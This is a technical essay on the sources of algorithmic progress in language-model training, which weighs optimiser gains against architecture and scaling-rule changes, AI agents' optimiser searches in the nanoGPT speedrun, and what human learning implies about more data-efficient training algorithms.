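The move from LSTMs to transformers changed the exponent considerably, while the four newer components hardly changed it. By the formula for optimisers with different exponents, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to 2017 budgets gives an advantage of about 77×.

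Another gain that grows with scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.4 times larger and the data set 1.9 times larger for each tenfold increase in compute. In their 2022 work on Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, roughly 3.2 times each. The two rules give similar results at small scale but differ more as compute budgets grow.

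Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Source | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total, and neither is an optimiser. "Everything else" includes an assumed 2× for mixtures of experts, which leaves only about 1.3× for the rest of that category.

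An optimiser's advantage would depend on scale if it changed the scaling exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues also ran the scaling experiment with SGD. They used a momentum of 0.98 and no weight decay, as Srećković and colleagues had recommended. SGD's losses fell with scale at nearly the same rate as AdamW's, which suggests that AdamW's advantage is a constant factor. The evidence is weaker than for the LSTM, because the SGD runs were less stable and their curve bends slightly at the start.

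### The optimiser's share

On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 1.67× is about 6% of the reconstructed total, or 5% of 22,000×. At the rate in the 2024 study, the field makes that much progress in six months. These percentages depend heavily on how Gundlach and colleagues compared the optimisers.

They measured the 1.67× with batches of 64 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 8,000 tokens, where SGD comes close to Adam. Orvieto and Gower used batches of about 524,000 tokens, and SGD with clipping ended with a loss 0.55 higher than Adam's. Making up that difference would take roughly 60 times more compute under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their modern transformer. This conversion is crude, because the two studies used different text and the law assumes the best balance of model size and data, but the gap at large batch sizes is clearly much more than 1.67×.

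The small figure is right for FLOP, and the large one for training time on big clusters, which need large batches. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale a transformer trained with SGD at more than 128 sequences per batch. Adam therefore helped make the millionfold growth in training compute possible, but the historical accounts count that contribution as compute rather than algorithmic progress.

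The credit Adam gets also depends on the order in which the changes are counted. The best LSTMs mostly used plain SGD or RMSprop, so Adam was worth less to them than to transformers. Suppose Adam saves nothing on an LSTM, and a transformer is 10 times as efficient as the LSTM with SGD and 17 times as efficient with Adam. If Adam is counted first, it gets no credit and the transformer gets 17×, but if the transformer is counted first, it gets 10× and Adam gets 1.7×. Both accounts are valid because the 17× gain requires both changes.

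### A rate that depends on the starting point

When an innovation saves more compute at larger scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline algorithm. Suppose a laboratory adopts the transformer and keeps it unchanged, but uses four times as much compute each year. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the square root of compute, the laboratory's measured efficiency relative to the LSTM doubles each year, even though its algorithm stays the same.

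| Year | Compute | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the first year's transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10× | 1× |
| 1 | 4 | 20× | 1× |
| 2 | 16 | 40× | 1× |
| 3 | 64 | 80× | 1× |

The laboratory's algorithms improve by 100% a year relative to the LSTM, but not at all relative to the laboratory's earlier transformer. Gundlach and colleagues get a similar result for transformers with mixtures of experts. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at 2×.

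A residual measure would attribute this growth to a series of new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stagnate, however good the algorithms became.

An optimiser's contribution is much easier to measure when its advantage is constant. If AdamW is 1.67 times as efficient as SGD at every scale, it adds that factor once, however much compute grows afterwards. But its share of total progress shrinks as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows. If the two gains multiply, AdamW's share of the combined gain on a log scale is about 20% at a loss of 5.3, where the transformer's advantage is 7.9×, and about 6% at 2023 scale.

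### How reliable is the reconstruction?

The largest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, moves the total from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes remain the largest part throughout, so their dominance is better established than the size of the total.

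Poor tuning could also have exaggerated the difference in exponents. The team swept the learning rate separately for LSTMs and transformers, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs. A better recipe for LSTMs might narrow the gap, just as better settings narrowed the gap between SGD and Adam. It is also unclear whether developers ever followed Kaplan's rule closely enough to gain 3.7× by abandoning it.

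The reconstruction also falls short of 22,000× by a factor of about 6.5. The gap could come from better data, better tokenisers, errors in the exponents or many small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Some of those improvements may be unpublished methods inside companies, and outside researchers cannot tell how many of them concern optimisers. The experiments also exclude gains from post-training and cover innovations only up to 2023, before Muon and SOAP.

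### Two inferences from a small share

This record can be read as evidence that optimisers have little room left to improve. The 1.67× gain is a constant factor, similar in kind to the 1.1 to 1.4× that matrix-based optimisers save over AdamW in fair tests. If those gains multiplied, the largest would bring the total improvement since SGD to about 2.3×, or roughly ten months of progress at the rate in the 2024 study. Neither gain comes with a clear change in the scaling exponent.

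Small past gains from optimisers are weak evidence that future gains will be small. The record measures the difference between two existing methods, SGD and AdamW, not how far either is from the best possible optimiser. Someone applying the same reasoning to network design in 2016 would have expected little from new architectures, and the transformer was introduced the next year. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. An optimiser whose advantage grows with scale could look ordinary in small tests, so the record may lack one partly because researchers tested at small scale.

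A small past gain from optimisers also does not show that the field neglected them and that large gains remain. It could mean that few people tried to improve them, or that many tried and found little. The historical estimates cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not measure effort.

Counting only changes of optimiser also misses some progress in optimisation. Moving the normalisation step saved more compute than switching to AdamW, and researchers generally made that change because it makes training more stable. Engineers can solve a training problem by changing the update rule or by redesigning the network so that existing rules work better. If they mostly redesigned the network, the gains attributed to architecture include some that a better optimiser might otherwise have supplied. Some of the improvement that a better optimiser could have made in 2017 may therefore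 already have been achieved.

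## Does the long search for better optimisers show that little is left?

Another argument that little is left to find is based on how hard researchers have searched, which records of past gains don't show. Many able people have looked for better optimisers for a long time, and they have found little even though a big success would have brought them rewards and attention.

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argued along these lines in 2023 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that heavy investment in AI might lead to a method far better than the current ones. Pope listed eleven approaches already tried, including neural networks trained to act as optimisers, program searches for better update rules, and efficient second-order corrections to gradient descent. He concluded, "Mostly, these don't work very well."

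### Hundreds of rivals to Adam

*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) listed more than a hundred optimisers for deep learning and tested fifteen of the most popular on eight problems, with four tuning budgets and four learning-rate schedules. Across 53,760 training runs, no optimiser was clearly best, and no newer method consistently beat Adam. Running several optimisers at their default settings and keeping the best result worked about as well as tuning one of them. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that "there are now enough optimizers" and asked for methods that differed more from the existing ones.

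The benchmark covered only part of the field. The longest runs took about five and a half hours on one older chip, and none of the networks was a transformer. The fifteen methods did not include Shampoo, which was already two years old. The results are good evidence that small changes to Adam and SGD bring little improvement, but they are not evidence about the matrix-based methods that later did better.

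The tutorial *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* similarly describes the years since as a "mess of attempts to improve Adam", most of which failed. One of its examples is the *Smol Training Playbook* of 2025, whose developers tried newer optimisers and went back to AdamW.

### Optimisers designed by machines

Researchers can also train an optimiser instead of writing one. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes an optimiser made of neural networks. For each weight matrix, one network reads summary statistics, such as the average gradient, the current loss and the fraction of training completed, and sets the weights of a tiny second network, which calculates the change to each parameter. Metz and colleagues trained VeLO by randomly changing its weights and moving towards the changes that gave lower final losses on a wide variety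 of small training tasks. This took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip).

Adam with a tuned learning rate needed more than four times as many steps to match VeLO on about half of 83 small test tasks. But VeLO fell behind other optimisers on models with more than about 500 million parameters and in runs of more than about 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and made less progress per step than an untuned Adafactor, even with batches four times as large. Metz and colleagues point out that few of the tasks used to train VeLO had models with even 25 million parameters.

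Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO independently on four AlgoPerf tasks. They compared it with five ordinary optimisers at default settings, and it had the lowest training loss on only one task. They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because the user must enter the expected number of training steps. When they entered the number that would fill the time limit, VeLO missed the training target for predicting clicks on adverts but reached the one for molecules. When they entered three quarters of that number, it reached the advert target but missed the molecule one.

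A search can also look for a short, readable program instead of training a network. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, started from AdamW and repeatedly inserted, deleted or altered lines of its code, keeping the versions that trained small models best. They then removed superfluous steps, partly by hand. The result was Lion, which keeps one running average m of the gradients g:

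θ ← θ − η sign(0.9m + 0.1g) − η λ θ

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

This is close to the signed momentum that people had already designed by hand, but it puts extra weight on the latest gradient. The search took about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth of VeLO's chip time, though on an old generation of chips.

Chen and colleagues tested candidate programs on tasks that took less than 20 minutes on one chip, whereas the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. The programs often kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on a task about 500 times larger, so the team tested the best ones on a series of larger tasks. Lion cut the compute for one set of image models by up to a factor of five, and it doubled the speed of training a 731-million-parameter language model on books. But on language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, it reached the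 same perplexity as Adafactor. In the later benchmark by Wen and colleagues, Lion was slightly slower than AdamW.

*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, describes a general problem with the automated discovery of optimisers. An update rule that performs best on small tasks will carry over to full-scale training only if those tasks have similar loss surfaces, gradient noise and hardware limits.

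### Large claims that shrank

Gains reported for optimisers designed by people have also not always appeared in later tests. *Sophia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) divided each parameter's update by an estimate of the loss's curvature for that parameter, refreshed every few training steps, and capped the result. The paper reported that the optimiser needed half the steps, compute and time that Adam did on models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *No Train No Gain* (2023) tested Sophia and Lion on BERT, an older language model, and found both about equal to AdamW.

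A claim can also become exaggerated as readers pass it on. Google's AutoBound library calculates guaranteed upper bounds on a function near a given point. One of its applications, SafeRate, uses Adam's update direction but chooses the learning rate that minimises such a bound on the loss. In a demonstration, SafeRate reached a loss far below Adam's on a logarithmic plot, and a reader in one online discussion wondered whether this was a huge advance.

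Others in the discussion pointed out how little the plot showed. The network had a single hidden layer and learned from a subset of the MNIST handwritten digits. Adam did as well as SafeRate until the loss was far lower than any large training run would reach. The demonstration also used exact gradients, without which SafeRate does not guarantee that the loss will fall. Each step took about twice as long. SafeRate's remaining contribution was a way to set the learning rate automatically, which researchers had been attempting for decades.

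A method that sets its own learning rate would still be useful if it worked as well as manual tuning. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues, 2025) tested several other methods of this kind on eight AlgoPerf tasks. They performed poorly with the default settings from the literature. Even after a search for a single configuration that suited all eight tasks, the best of them did slightly worse than NAdamW tuned the same way.

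### What Muon gained in the speedrun

The most successful recent optimiser came out of a contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants race to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. The contest's code repository, *modded nanogpt*, lists the first records.

| Date | Time in minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 | Starting code |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | Tuned learning rate and rotary encoding of word positions |
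| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon |
| 11 October 2024 | 22.3 | Improvements to Muon |

Muon made training in the speedrun 1.26 times as fast at first, and 1.41 times as fast after a week of improvements. The previous record had brought a slightly larger speedup, a factor of 1.43, through a better learning rate and position encoding. *Muon optimizer*, the page for Muon's software package, gives Muon's speedup as 1.35 and reports that Muon also cut the record for training an image classifier on an A100 chip from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds.

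Later records are harder to interpret because entrants may change almost anything. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists extra connections between layers, shorter attention windows, low-precision arithmetic and faster communication between chips among the changes that cut the time to 2 minutes 20 seconds. That is about 19 times as fast as the starting code. The first two Muon records account for about 12% of this speedup on a logarithmic scale. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* separates savings in FLOP from those due to faster software and attributes almost all of the improvement to the FLOP savings. But those savings come from both better optimisers and better architectures.

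The contest's optimiser track, which fixes the network and counts only steps, comes closer to isolating the effect of the update rule. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, gives the example of replacing Adam with Shampoo. But entrants can also change the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights and some other settings, so a record on this track may not come from a better update rule.

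Pope's verdict on second-order corrections has been too harsh since Muon appeared, if these include Shampoo and its relatives. In careful tests, these methods reduce the number of tokens needed by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, and Muon has trained some of the strongest open models. PyTorch, a widely used software library, now includes Muon and has an option to reuse the learning rate and weight decay tuned for AdamW. Pope's verdict on learned optimisers and program search still looks about right. He also allowed for exceptions by writing "mostly", and a factor of 1.4 is far from the kind of breakthrough he was arguing against.

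### AI agents join the search

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 19 existing speedrun records, starting from the previous record's code and sometimes with hints. A year later, agents were setting records themselves. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the optimiser track for two weeks, making about 10,000 runs that used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Their best result needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later compared 18 models over 153 autonomous sessions. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps, 9% fewer than the human record. The next best model needed 2,920.

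Neither result shows how much came from new ideas and how much from tuning. A fair control would give an existing optimiser the same number of runs to adjust its settings. When Chen and colleagues searched for Lion, they gave AdamW four times as much compute for tuning as the program search used, and the search still found better programs for the small task.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTScientist*, divided the search among four language-model agents. One proposes hypotheses, another turns them into short programs in a restricted language, a third tests the programs and a fourth reviews the results. Their best discovery, RS-MR, modifies Muon by evening out the rows of the momentum matrix before orthogonalising it, then shrinking the update in blocks where the momentum and the latest gradient disagree.

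Li and colleagues compared RS-MR with existing optimisers on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, using the same data, batch size and number of steps for each. RS-MR's final loss was 0.57% lower than Muon's. According to the scaling law that Volkova and colleagues fitted to AdamW, this is equivalent to training on roughly 16% more tokens. The conversion is crude because the two studies used different text.

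Even that gain is uncertain. The team chose RS-MR partly for its results in similar long runs, which favours a candidate that happened to do well in them. AdamW's loss was 12% higher than Muon's, a much wider gap than in careful comparisons, so some of the existing optimisers probably had poor settings. The run was also short, at about three tokens per parameter. Li and colleagues say that RS-MR needs tests on larger models and longer runs.

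*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports a 52× speed-up on a task in which the company's model improves training code. This does not demonstrate a better optimiser, because training code can run faster without making more progress per step or token.

### Would these searches have found a large gain?

Researchers have searched hard for better optimisers, but much of their effort went into similar ideas. Even the search that found Lion, which could in principle produce any program built from 45 mathematical functions, limited each candidate to storing no more than AdamW does. That limit excluded SOAP, which stores about three times as much.

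There are also far more possible programs than any search could test. With five variables and two inputs per line, there are about 3 × 10³⁰ programs of ten lines. Each run of the search for Lion tested 20,000 to 30,000 programs. Most possible programs are useless or duplicates, so the untested ones may not include anything valuable. When Chen and colleagues tried more than 2 million programs at random, the best was clearly worse than AdamW. Good update rules are evidently rare, so it is hard to tell whether no better one exists or one exists that nobody has found.

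A better optimiser might also go unnoticed. Journals and conferences rejected the AdamW paper three times, according to the tutorial, partly because it lacked a theoretical justification. Shampoo appeared in 2018, but its close relative Muon became popular only after 2024. Engineers have good reason to ignore most new claims, because there are hundreds of optimisers and many exaggerated speed-ups, often measured against weak baselines. Kasimbeg and colleagues suspect that uneven tuning has led the field to many false conclusions and dead ends. However, Moonshot AI adapted Muon for large models within months of Muon's first speedrun record. Simple, public methods that are easy to test can spread quickly, so an overlooked gain is more likely to be hard to implement or measure.

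Tests at full scale are expensive, so researchers may have missed an optimiser whose advantage grows with model size. Even laboratories with enough chips risk wasting an expensive run if they try an unproven optimiser. The tutorial mentions a major language model whose release was delayed because its developers tried a new method.

Hardware and network design also favour existing optimisers. Researchers might abandon a method after its first timing test if it relied even more than SOAP on operations that chips perform slowly. And because engineers developed today's networks with Adam and its relatives, a new optimiser might need a different network to perform at its best, but most benchmarks don't allow changes to the network.

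A company that found an optimiser twice as efficient as Muon would have a strong reason to keep it private, so the published record may understate what researchers have found. The company would already be using the optimiser, so it would be closer to the limit than outsiders think, while everyone else could still catch up.

### The same obstacles face the next search

These objections weaken the inference that no large gain exists, but they give less support to the hope that someone will soon find one. If high costs, unsuitable chips and fixed network designs kept past researchers from finding a better optimiser, they will also hinder future researchers.

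Suppose that, before any search, there was an even chance that an optimiser twice as efficient as today's exists. Failing to find one lowers that chance, and a better search lowers it more.

| Chance that the past search would have found it, if it exists | Chance that it exists, given the failure | Chance that a new search of the same quality finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 8% |
| 30% | 41% | 12% |

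If the past search was weak, a better optimiser is over four times as likely to exist, but the chance of finding it with a similar search rises only from 8% to 12%. The starting odds are invented, and a repeated search would probably miss the same things as the first, which would make the chances in the last column even lower. Past search effort is therefore better evidence of what researchers will find with familiar methods than of how much training efficiency can still improve.

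The outlook improves if the next search is better than the last. In the second row, a new search with an 80% chance of finding a better optimiser, if one exists, would raise the final figure from 12% to 33%. AI agents could improve the search by testing many more ideas, including combinations of optimisers and network designs that people have not had time to try. However, large tests would still take a lot of compute. In Prime Intellect's two-week search, the average run used only 1.4 chip-hours, so the agents were still choosing optimisers by how well they train small models.

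## Does human learning show that far better training algorithms exist?

One working example would show that a better training algorithm exists, even if every search for one had failed. The human brain may be that example, because children learn to talk, reason and follow a story from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on. Brains obey the same physics as computers, so some procedure must be able to learn this much from so few words. It is less clear how much of this efficiency comes from the procedure, since a child also has senses, a very large brain and whatever evolution built into that brain.

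### The gap in words and the gap in computation

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 forum post that disputes the argument, gives the usual figures. A child has heard about 100 million words by the age of 12 or 13. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. A hundred million words are about 130 million tokens, so these models trained on between 110,000 and 300,000 times as much language as a child hears. That is a gap of more than five orders of magnitude, though the post puts it at roughly four.

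The gap in computation is far smaller. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, explains the usual estimate in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). It comes from Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, which uses Joe Carlsmith's median estimate that simulating a brain needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so simulating a brain from birth to adulthood would take about 10²⁴ FLOP.

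Training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. The table applies this rule to two models from 2024. For DeepSeek-V3, it counts only the 37 billion parameters that the model uses for any one token. The largest runs since then have probably used more compute.

| Learner | Text in tokens | Total FLOP | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child up to age 12 | 130 million | 4 × 10²³ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
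| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10¹² |

On these figures, the brain does over a thousand times as much computation per token as the larger model. Most of that computation goes into seeing, moving and everything else a child does, but the brain clearly doesn't learn with both less data and less computation than the model.

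The estimate of the brain's computing power could be wrong by orders of magnitude. In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physical limits of brains and chips, Jacob Cannell estimates it from the activity of synapses, the connections between neurons. If 200 trillion synapses each act once every two seconds, and each action is worth one to ten FLOP, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Others would put the figure higher. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* mentions a study that needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron, though much of that complexity may do nothing useful.

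Cotra also multiplied the lifetime figure by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts. That gives 10²⁷ FLOP. Byrnes considers this double counting, because an estimate in FLOP already describes what a computer would need. He thinks the true factor is far below 1, since a computer could run the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating its neurons. For example, one line of code that computes a sine wave could replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

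The low end of Cannell's range gives a lifetime total of 10²³ FLOP, about 360 times less than it took to train the larger Llama model. Cotra's adjusted figure is about 28 times more than that training run. We therefore cannot tell from these estimates whether a brain-like algorithm would need less computation than today's training runs.

### Byrnes and Cannell on learning algorithms

Byrnes expects very large gains from an algorithm like the brain's. His 2021 argument assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep learning, and that people will eventually understand it. He says he doesn't exactly believe these assumptions. If they hold, he puts the chance that training such a system to be capable of transforming the world would cost less than $10 million at more than 25%.

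Byrnes has since guessed that a human-level system would need something like one consumer gaming GPU, "even for training from scratch". In the comments on the 2026 post, he says this guess rests mainly on his view of how much computation the brain does, not on how little data it needs. Rebutting the data comparison therefore leaves most of his argument unaffected. But the argument depends on judgements about what neurons compute, and estimates of that already differ widely.

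Cannell argues that the brain is close to the physical limits for a machine that runs on 10 watts. Those limits concern hardware, such as the energy used per operation, so training algorithms could still be far from their own limits. On this point Cannell and Byrnes are fairly close, though their conclusions sound opposed. Cannell thinks the brain can probably still teach engineers ways of learning that are more efficient than SGD. He estimates that if we knew the brain's remaining secrets, about a thousand GPUs could train a brain-sized model in roughly a month, for about $1 million.

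Cannell argues that deep learning and the brain belong to the same broad class of efficiency, because both improve as a power of the computation they use. Even if that is right, SGD could still be much less efficient than the brain, since two learners whose curves have the same shape can differ by a factor of 100,000 in the data they need.

### What else a child has

Many striking comparisons involve people who already know a great deal. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after about 17 years of learning about objects, motion and other people. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed familiar cues from a simple video game. When the main visual cues for objects were hidden, players took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under two.

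Byrnes accepts that the driving comparison is unfair but thinks a fairer one still favours people. He argues that no existing general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours, because the makers of self-driving cars would already have used it. The post's author replies that such a system might be too large for a car's computer. Prior learning also can't explain the gap in words, because a person's words are counted from birth.

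Evolution is a better candidate, but it can have supplied only a small amount of information. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. Cannell puts the capacity of the brain's synapses at about 10¹⁵ bits. Even if every gene described the brain, the genome could specify less than a hundred-thousandth of that. It could hold a wiring plan, a learning rule and innate drives such as curiosity, but not a vocabulary or an encyclopaedia. Something that short might be easy to copy once understood, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it.

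Children also learn from far more than words. The post estimates that each eye has a million nerve fibres carrying about 10 bits per second each, and that the second eye adds only 20% because the two views overlap. By age 12, after 200 million waking seconds, a child has taken in 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits through the eyes. That is about 15 times the 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits in 40 trillion tokens of text, at 4 bits per token.

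Byrnes points out that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. He recalls, without having checked, that more than 99% of sensory data is visual. If so, a blind child receives at most a seventh of the information in the text corpus. The post's own guess is that the other senses together carry about as much information as vision. A blind child would then still receive much more information than the model. Either way, the quantity of visual data cannot be essential to human intelligence.

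Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain is large. It has about 150 trillion synapses, which is about 15 times the rumoured size of Claude Mythos if one synapse counts as one parameter. But the usual scaling law limits how much data a larger model can save. In the fit for AdamW by Volkova and colleagues, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens has a model penalty of 0.193 and a data penalty of 0.113. An infinitely large model would have no model penalty, so it could reach the same loss with a data penalty of 0.306, which requires about 2.2 billion tokens. That is 14 times less data, or little more than one of the five orders of magnitude. However, the law describes training that uses each text once, and it may fail so far from the sizes tested.

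Finally, language models and people learn different skills. A language model learns to predict text in many languages and on almost any subject, and the post notes that models from 2022 were already better than people at guessing the next token. Some of the model's trillions of training tokens go toward that breadth. Training a model on only as much text as a child encounters would be a fairer test.

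### Experience or computation?

A machine can learn from less experience if it does more computation on each example. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system, learns a model of how a game behaves and uses that model to plan. According to *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, two hours of play per Atari game gave it a median score 1.29 times the human baseline, though it beat that baseline on only 15 of 26 games. The post predicts that most further gains in data efficiency will also come from using more computation per example.

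Byrnes objects that such counts leave out most of the practice. If a program needs only 100 real games but simulates 40 million internally, he still considers the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. Cannell makes a similar point about Go. AlphaZero matched human champions after about 40,000 games, roughly what a professional plays in ten years, but it examined at least ten times as many imagined positions per move as a human does. The brain therefore seems to learn more from each position it considers. This difference is some of the strongest evidence that the brain has a better algorithm, though it hardly matters to a laboratory with little data and plenty of chips.

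### Training on a child's share of text

Several teams have tried to train the best model they can on a small, fixed amount of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues used 200 million tokens and put no limit on computation. They first trained on the same text repeatedly and enlarged the model, as earlier work had recommended. Beyond a certain point this made results worse because the models overfitted, memorising the training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

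Stronger weight decay prevented this. The best strength for their largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the customary 0.1. Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. In the table, data efficiency is the amount of text the earlier recipe would need to match the result, divided by the amount used. The first row shows the best loss they found by trying different model sizes and numbers of passes through the text. The other two rows are estimates that assume infinitely large models and, in the last row, infinitely many of them.

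| Recipe | Estimated best loss | Estimated data efficiency | Highest measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text and larger models | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| With strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| With strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

Kim and colleagues used AdamW throughout, so none of this gain came from a new optimiser. Weight decay is a term in AdamW's formula, but here it helped by limiting memorisation, not by making the training loss fall faster.

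The best measured result came from an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. If each model read the text 16 times, as the team's rule for ensembles implies, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 11,000 times as much compute as a Chinchilla-optimal run on the same 200 million tokens. Using the ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because all five models must run for every prediction, but a single model can learn to imitate an ensemble. In one test, a model one eighth the size of the ensemble it imitated kept 83% of the improvement.

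The same paper's larger claim, a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, needs more caution. Kim and colleagues base it on eight models given extra training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, which scored slightly higher than one model trained on the full 73 billion. But the eight models beat the default recipe on 4 billion tokens by 10 percentage points, and 3.9 of those points came from using a smaller batch. The run on 73 billion tokens used the original settings, so better tuning would probably have narrowed the advantage.

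*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) shows how much one setting can distort such comparisons. On 100 million tokens with the usual weight decay, an ordinary language model had a loss of 3.88, while a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked words, had a loss of 3.60. With much stronger weight decay, the ordinary model's loss fell to 3.42 and the diffusion model's to 3.48. The diffusion model had seemed better at learning from scarce data because the ordinary model was poorly tuned.

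The NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest run by Q Labs, also uses 100 million tokens, about as much language as a child hears by the age of ten. It sets no limit on computation. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) uses the contest's setting to test a way of building an ensemble with less computation. The method raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles and saves a copy of the model at the end of each. Each new copy learns partly from the text and partly by imitating the previous copy's predictions, and a final step sets how much weight each copy gets. The computation figures below use the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token and leave out the computation needed for imitation.

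| Method, with models of 1.8 billion parameters | Passes through the text | Loss | Data efficiency | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | About 10 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | About 12 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| q0, longer run | 960 | 2.987 | About 12.9 | 1.0 × 10²¹ |

Here data efficiency is measured relative to nanochat, a public recipe for training small language models, so the figures aren't comparable with those of Kim and colleagues. When Mandal and colleagues removed the imitation step from the 256-pass run, q0 lost more than half of its advantage over the eight separate models. The longer run took almost four times the computation but raised data efficiency by less than a tenth.

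*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) replaced AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser, among other changes, and also trained on 100 million tokens. An earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP and got worse with more computation. Better rules for setting the learning rate and weight decay, together with ensembling, lowered the loss to 3.27 at the same budget and below 3.20 at ten times that budget. Baron and colleagues reproduced the earlier recipe in their new set-up, so Muon is unlikely to explain this improvement, but the result does not show how much Muon contributes when data are scarce.

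The BabyLM Challenge, another contest, uses 100 million words as its estimate of a child's experience. Humans may learn efficiently because children get simple lessons before hard ones. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* reports that entries that ordered their training text this way improved little.

Some methods save data without requiring more computation. The same post describes *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), in which a model first trained on 160 million tokens of synthetic grid patterns and had to infer the rule behind each one. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that started from scratch, and ended with up to 6% lower perplexity. Training first on the grid patterns also worked better than training first on ten times as many tokens of web text. The patterns contain no facts about the world, so the benefit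 probably came from a better starting point for learning, which is roughly what evolution may have given the brain.

### Which claim does the human example test?

Even a 13-fold gain in data efficiency covers only about a fifth of the gap between children and language models on a logarithmic scale. The rest could come from differences in senses, size, evolved structure, or what the two learn, or from a better way of learning. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

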